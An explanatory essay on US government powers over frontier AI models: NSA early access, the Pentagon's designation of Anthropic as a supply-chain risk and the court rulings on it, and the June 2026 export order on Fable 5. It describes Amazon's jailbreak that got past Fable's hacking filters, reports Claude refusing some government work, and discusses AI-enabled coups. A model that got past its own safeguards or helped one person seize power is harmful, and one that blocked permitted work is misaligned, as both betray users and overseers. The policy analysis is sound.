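The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and collects foreign intelligence by breaking into other people's. Its defensive side wants to find and close holes in common software, while its offensive side wants them left open. Techdirt's *To The NSA, The Word 'Security' Is Synonymous With 'Gaping, Unpatched Holes'* dates from 2016, when the agency planned to merge the two sides and had roughly twice as many offensive cyber staff as defensive. Critics feared that the offensive side would absorb the defensive one.

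The NSA has since given defence more prominence. It set up a cybersecurity directorate in 2019, and in January 2020 it publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. An agency that cared only about spying would have kept the flaw secret. But a handful of announced disclosures doesn't show what the NSA does with the other flaws it finds.

It makes sense for the June order to let the NSA's director designate covered frontier models, since few other people in government know as much about hacking. But the NSA also has an interest in keeping some flaws secret. Ball points out that Mythos may help companies such as Microsoft find flaws that the US government already knows about and has chosen not to disclose. Every such discovery makes the public safer but deprives the agency of a way into someone's network. Ball would happily accept that trade, but an NSA official responsible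 for foreign intelligence might not, and could prefer that vendors receive the model a little later.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has ever delayed a model for this reason. The order also limits the temptation, because access is voluntary and the government's head start over trusted partners lasts at most 30 days, though it could still find many flaws in that time.

### What happens to a flaw found in those 30 days?

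The order's text in the Federal Register does not require that such a flaw be reported to the vendor, and it does not mention the equities process. It provides for rules on "use" and "nondisclosure", but these are meant to protect the developer's model and trade secrets. The clearinghouse exists to get flaws patched, but the order does not require officials who are testing a model to send it what they find. The unpublished framework may deal with this, but the vendors of the affected software have no way of knowing whether it does.

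Existing policy fills part of the gap. The equities process applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw that is not public, and it makes no difference whether a person or a model found it. But the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, and it leaves out badly configured systems. Applied to early access, the wording leads to these results:

| How the government learns of the problem | Does the equities process apply? |
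| --- | --- |
| NSA staff find a new flaw with a developer's model | Yes, unless a classified exception covers it |
| The developer finds a flaw and tells the government before the vendor | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| The developer tells the vendor first, and the government hears before there is a patch | No, because the vendor already knows |
| A test reveals that an organisation has set up its network badly | No, because the software itself has no new flaw |

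Anthropic normally tells the vendor about a flaw first. SecPod's *What Happens After Mythos Finds a Vulnerability* describes a policy in which people review each finding before it goes to the maintainers, and publication comes later. As a result, most of Anthropic's discoveries never reach the equities board. In November, though, about 4,500 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no patch. If an agency learned the details of one, the equities process would not stop it from using the flaw before the maintainers fixed it, although other laws and internal rules might.

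The exception for agreements with partners might also keep flaws secret. A developer that lends the NSA an unreleased model will want a confidentiality agreement, and a careless or very cautious lawyer could read it as forbidding the agency to disclose flaws the model found. The developer is unlikely to want this, since every affected vendor would complain to it. But the annex is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the exception covers such agreements.

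The equities process is also only executive policy. Congress requires the annual numbers, but the president can change how the board decides, or add exceptions, without Congress's approval. A developer that wants flaws reported to vendors would have a stronger guarantee if it wrote that requirement into its own access agreement.

### Models for the whole security workforce

Three days after signing the order on early access, President Trump signed a memorandum on a different subject, the everyday use of AI by soldiers, spies and other national security staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to quickly give national security staff at large access to leading frontier models. The defense secretary and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing rules so that they could bring in new models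 quickly from several suppliers.

Using several suppliers makes sense for a government that cannot predict which company will lead. Uren (2026) had argued in April, in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, that the NSA and Cyber Command needed models from every American AI company because the best one for hacking might change at any time.

The memorandum covers far more than hacking. It calls for updated policy on autonomous weapons, a test range for national security uses of AI, and more computing power for the agencies. It also offers willing companies help protecting their models from theft, including joint security exercises and staff vetting. It does not deal with reporting software flaws to vendors.

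None of this is improper in itself. Governments routinely buy software for their armed forces, and an analyst who uses a model to translate intercepted messages does not make hospitals less secure. But operational use has a different purpose from finding and fixing flaws, and it needs different limits. A tester needs a model for a few weeks and can work with a small team, while an intelligence service wants it for as long as it is useful and for as many staff as can use it well. Testing succeeds when a vendor fixes the flaw, but that fix may end the operation of a team that is using the flaw to break into a foreign network.

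The same people can use the same model to fix flaws and to exploit them. The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos on foreign networks as well as on those of the US military. If its staff find a flaw in a program that runs on both, their original purpose in using the model won't determine whether they get the flaw fixed or keep it for their own use.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system that national security staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to insist on this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its tools during a war. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

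The same condition would remove one of the main protections for a model on loan to testers, the developer's ability to withdraw access. A developer would normally withdraw access if it learned that its model was being used for something it had not agreed to. Anthropic had this kind of control when it decided to hold back Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. If the agency had already moved the model into operational use under a contract of this kind, the company could no longer withdraw it on its own.

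Some civil liberties groups want firmer outside limits on such uses. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's commitments on rights and privacy as "lip service". *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as their public release. The 30-day limit in the June order does not cover those uses, because it sets no end date for what the government does with a model afterwards.

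## Which wider powers over AI could a state hold or claim?

An access agreement does not give a government the authority to decide what happens to a model after testing. In the United States, the government could seek that authority through a new licensing law, statutes written for wartime, its buying power, or ownership of the developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two such powers at a single meeting, and litigation over the one it used was still going on in November.

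### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer needs official permission before it releases a model, and possibly before it trains one. The June order bars the use of its early access scheme for licensing, and no other federal law sets up a licensing system, so Congress would have to create one. The EU can already restrict or withdraw a model, but mainly after it is on the market.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a country could introduce licensing in stages. Developers would first tell the government about large training runs they planned. Later they would have to submit evidence that a run was acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do, and eventually regulators could refuse permission, as they can for rocket launches. Officials would make a second decision before release, and could demand more tests, stronger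 protections or further training if independent tests did not show that the model was safe enough.

The rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power. The usual figure in 2024 was 10^26 operations, five times Belfield's figure for training GPT-4. Governments could enforce the rules by controlling the supply of advanced AI chips, so that a company that refused oversight could not get enough to train a frontier model. Belfield acknowledges that the plan makes less sense if developers learn to build frontier models with far less computing. One country's licence also cannot stop a developer elsewhere from publishing the weights of a comparable model.

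The statute determines how well courts can check a licensing office. If the statute sets a deadline, requires written reasons and allows an appeal, a judge can examine a refusal. Without a deadline, officials can block a model by not answering.

### The Defense Production Act

The US Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct where scarce materials and services go and require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a literal reading might let the government claim so much of the country's AI computing that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders, but the effect would be close to nationalisation. Lawyers dispute whether a president could do this, especially without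 approval from Congress or the courts.

It is also unclear whether the act could force a developer to change its product. A familiar use of the act is to require a company to fill the army's orders first for something it already sells. Ordering a company to drop its terms of use, or to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks, would go further. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with an order to supply its model without restrictions but never issued one, so no judge had to decide whether it would have been lawful.

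### Emergency shutdown

A government might want to stop a model from running at all, for instance if criminals were using it in a wave of attacks. The closest American statute is probably Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president close or take over communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind, and nobody has tested whether a data centre that runs an AI model would count as a communications facility.

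The proclamation is the main check before a shutdown order takes effect. A court could review the order later, but by then every customer would have lost the service, including any hospital that relied on it. A shutdown works only on models that the developer hosts.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a more careful version for a government-run project. The project would list in advance the risks that require a halt, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger one. The list would also restrain officials, because others could check whether it included the emergency the officials cited.

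### State ownership

If the state buys a minority stake, it gains votes and a share of the profits but cannot run the company. To take over a developer completely, it would need money from Congress for a purchase or a legal basis for a seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

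Some proposals go beyond owning one company and would bring all frontier development into a single national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is wise but suggests ways to make it safer, including a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block the training of new models, a protected channel for staff who disagree, and plans for responding if insiders try to seize power.

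Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, beginning with a pilot project, and expects the partnership to be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one state or by the big technology companies. Including allies would help only if they could withhold something the project needed, such as money, chips or staff, because otherwise the United States could ignore their objections.

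### Contract terms and the supply-chain label

A government can also use its position as a customer to set terms for AI suppliers. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This power comes from the government's ordinary legal authority to decide what to buy, and it is limited because a supplier can refuse the terms and lose the sale. That limit is much weaker if the government can penalize the supplier beyond the lost sale.

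The Pentagon can designate a company a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude the company as a supplier and keep other contractors from using the company's products in their Pentagon work. Two statutes provide this power, and the difference in their wording later mattered a great deal.

Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert sensitive national security systems. Section 4713, from a 2018 law, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology to disrupt or control how it works. Under both, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 law also gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless the matter is urgent.

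### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, before the company and the Pentagon fell out, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the military's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

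In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, one on lethal decisions and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible.

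The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two sides were mostly arguing about who decides which uses to allow. The Pentagon wanted to be free to do anything the law allowed without asking a supplier's permission, while Anthropic wanted safeguards beyond the law.

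On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

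Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade anyone who did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this order would stop military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as writing advertisements.

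The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day, relying on both statutes. On 4 March Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It needed two cases because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the 2018 law. In late March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under Section 3252. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk reported that after both rulings Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could still use Claude outside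 their Pentagon work.

That same month Anthropic announced Mythos, and parts of the government that had just ordered the company's removal wanted the new model. According to press reports that Judge Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together.

### The California ruling: punishment for speech

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her central finding was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for them. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic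 had not spoken.

In her view, it could not. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's assessment listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The friendly email of 4 March was hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

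She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process by acting without giving the company a chance to respond. She read the statute, Section 3252, as aimed at hidden sabotage by an adversary, which is very different from a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had dropped its early claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Once Claude is installed on military systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see how the military uses it.

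The procedure was also faulty. The record contained no evidence that anyone had considered less intrusive measures, and the official designated by the Pentagon's own rules had not written the risk assessment. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but in her view the government had gone beyond its role as a customer and used its sovereign power to punish a critic.

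Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the appeals case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The objection has some force, because a commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work as directed. It explains why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but not why a company that supplies the Pentagon with boots should also stop buying it.

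### The appeals ruling: a risk without a motive

Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the 2018 law on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

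Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile actors. The majority answered that "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully, with no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the risk lay in "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

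The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. On the speech claim, it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. In March, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had called the designation a fairly obvious punishment but questioned whether the punishment was for speech.

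Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

The two rulings can both stand because the statutes differ, with one referring to an "adversary" and the other to "any person". They are much harder to reconcile on motive, since the same secretary made both designations on the same day over the same dispute. The courts also saw the facts differently. Judge Lin described one episode in which Claude had refused government work, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. She also noted that an Anthropic executive had asked a question about the overseas operation,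 and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

Even if Claude's restrictions worried the Pentagon, it could have stopped buying the model, as Anthropic's lawyer argued at the appeals hearing in May (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and could no longer trust the company. A better answer is that Claude would remain in other contractors' products even if the Pentagon stopped buying it directly. But Judge Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this concern in his assessment and that ordinary procurement rules seem able to deal with it.

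On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

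The appeals ruling matters for early access because a developer that lends a model for testing will usually attach conditions. For example, an agency may be allowed to look for flaws in its own networks but not to use the model in operations. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could exclude a developer for insisting on such a condition. The designation would not stop the developer from releasing the model to everyone else, but a company with a lot of defence business might drop the condition to avoid being designated. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

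### The case for wider powers

Early access alone does not let a government stop a release, which requires some wider power. Suppose government testers find that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developer decides to release it anyway. Under a voluntary arrangement, officials can only object. The company would earn the revenue, while the public would bear most of the risk. Competition makes such a release more likely, because a developer that waits may lose customers to one that does not.

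Belfield notes that until recently, governments often learned of a new frontier model only when its developer announced it, and judged its dangers from harm that had already happened. That is tolerable for a product that fails in small ways at first, but not for one whose first misuse could cause a catastrophe. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee, which could justify keeping some products off the market.

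Security is another reason. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined foreign states without government help. A government that guards the weights will want some say over who handles them. Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods would also still agree that elected leaders, not a company's executives, should decide how an army fights.

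### The case against

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that a government could stop at a modest power. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, so to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, officials would also have to control open models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say where the controls should stop.

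Their best precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Belfield would reply that frontier training depends on physical chips that only a few companies make, and that a state can control those. Controlling chips works better against a new entrant than against a model whose weights are already public.

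Officials can also use a wide power against people they dislike. Judge Lin could find retaliation partly because Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media. A licensing office could conceal its reasons by requiring an extra round of tests from a critic but not from a friendly company, and a judge would see only the technical files.

The most serious objection is that control of AI could help a leader seize power or keep it unlawfully. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed one person, that protection would disappear. Both uses that Anthropic excluded are relevant to this risk, because autonomous weapons can fire on a crowd without soldiers who might refuse, and mass surveillance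 can find people organising protests. Amodei had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in an essay in January, a month before the deadline.

On this view, a single national project would be the most dangerous arrangement, because nobody outside it would have comparable systems. But the head of a dominant AI company could also misuse such systems, and voters cannot remove a chief executive. The argument therefore supports splitting control rather than leaving everything to companies. Under such a split, whoever can block a model would not also run the army's copy of it, and a court could overrule both. Under the June order, the official who designates covered models also leads the NSA and Cyber Command.

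### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way to compare these powers. They call a government intervention more extraordinary the more it shows three marks:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of expected harm and not harm that has happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
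- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive alternative would work. The table shows which marks apply to licensing, the designation of Anthropic and early access under the June order.

| | Licensing before release | Designation of Anthropic | Early access under the June order |
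| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precautionary? | Yes. The developer must wait even if nobody has been harmed | Yes. The Pentagon cited refusals and distrust, but no sabotage | Slightly. Officials look for possible harm but cannot stop the release |
| Burdens those not responsible? | Yes. Developers and law-abiding customers bear the cost of preventing misuse by others | Partly. The Pentagon blamed Anthropic itself, but contractors also had to stop using Claude in Pentagon work | Slightly. Developers give up time and some secrecy, and may decline |
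| Bypasses normal process? | Not if Congress passes a law with a right of appeal | Largely. A statute existed, but Hegseth announced the result first and gave Anthropic no hearing until afterwards | Partly. The president acted without Congress, and the framework is secret |

Licensing does better on the third mark than its critics sometimes allow, because a legislature can debate it and a court can review it. The safeguards in the 2018 law make the designation look stronger on this mark than it is. The Pentagon used the law's exception for urgent cases to postpone the hearing, even though the two sides had been exchanging polite emails for three months.

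When the June order was still a rumour, Kapoor and Narayanan placed voluntary testing before release fairly low on their scale, and thought it could give defenders useful time if officials did it well. Early access scores low mainly because a developer can refuse, but how freely it can refuse depends on the consequences. If a company agrees to a review because it fears a designation, the review burdens it much as a compulsory one would, and Congress has approved neither the review nor the use of the threat.

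## What happened when voluntary access met compulsory powers in June and July 2026?

On 12 June 2026 US officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model it had released three days earlier. Anthropic refused, and by that evening it was under an export control order. Two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back most of a launch, and OpenAI agreed.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards before launch.

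People close to Anthropic disagree about what the government said next. One told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If Anthropic had asked for that approval, it was already acting as if it needed a licence. Another, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said only that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected.

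Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios found that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

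Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and the company later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Jassy's call may therefore have sped up export controls that part of the government already wanted.

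The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. In a Politico report quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings, and officials thought the evidence was sufficient. Bessent told Amodei, "You're making the wrong decision," according to Digital Today.

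People on Anthropic's side recall a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline, so there was some time to talk but very little to test a technical claim. By about 10 p.m., nobody could use either model.

### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving foreign nationals anywhere, including its own staff, access to the two models. News Times (2026) reported this wording, from a copy seen by Bloomberg, and Lutnick's threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

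Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to block the model for Americans too. That is plausible, since the officials had asked for a complete withdrawal a few hours earlier.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department had never used one to control access to an AI model.

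He cited two powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second applies when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Whether these powers apply depends on what Anthropic exports when someone uses its model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But if a French engineer in Boston on a work visa asks Fable 5 to check some code, the engineer receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on the servers.

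Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model's technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill that passed the House in January would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A further problem with the second power is that it concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered Canadians as much as Russians.

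The government has some possible replies. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggests that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. Officials could also point to distillation, in which a rival developer trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies do this. Neither argument easily covers harmless requests from users abroad, such as someone in Toronto asking for help with a recipe.

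Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, although they review ordinary licence applications. He said no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

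### What Amazon's researchers found

David Sacks, who defended the order, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The company said this turned up a small number of minor, known vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

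Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the reported technique gave attackers nothing new, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

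But officials had more than one report to worry about. A jailbreak that works for a harmless task reveals a gap in the filters, and nobody could be sure that Friday afternoon how large the gap was. Anthropic had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public. At the launch, it had also warned that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. In hindsight, a pause of a few days would have hurt the company much less than the order did.

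The fix suggests that Anthropic was closer to being right about this jailbreak. The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the filter mostly moved the work to another model that could also do it.

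Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was the part of the Commerce Department that did such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That view seems unlikely to have led to an emergency order, unless officials were relying mainly on the NSA.

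### Twenty companies and a green light

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than filters.

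On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it to only about 20 companies. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this limited preview and that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved the participants. If OpenAI needed that approval, officials had a veto over who could use the model, which is more power than being told the names as a courtesy.

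OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* attributes the request for a staggered release to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 as below its highest category of hacking risk.

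OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day, and Altman began his public announcement of the change with "Bad news". The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from many people, including those who defend computer systems. It had agreed to it because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

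The government lifted its compulsory controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after two and a half weeks, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic meanwhile promised designated government partners more voluntary early access to its most advanced models and to the filters that protect them. It also offered staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for their research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Anthropic described these commitments as partly existing work and partly its own proposals, so it is unclear how much officials had demanded.

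On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. CAISI had done further tests on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official noted that the June order rules out mandatory licensing. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

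| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What officials did | Ordered a licence requirement for foreign nationals | Ordered the same | Asked for a limited preview |
| Could the company lawfully ignore it? | No | No | Yes |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic until 26 June, then selected US organisations | About 20 companies |
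| Length of the delay | About 19 days | 14 days for those organisations, longer for foreign partners | 13 days |

A week later CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One unnamed person said that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval for their partners. A person familiar with the matter said that the new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of these decisions.

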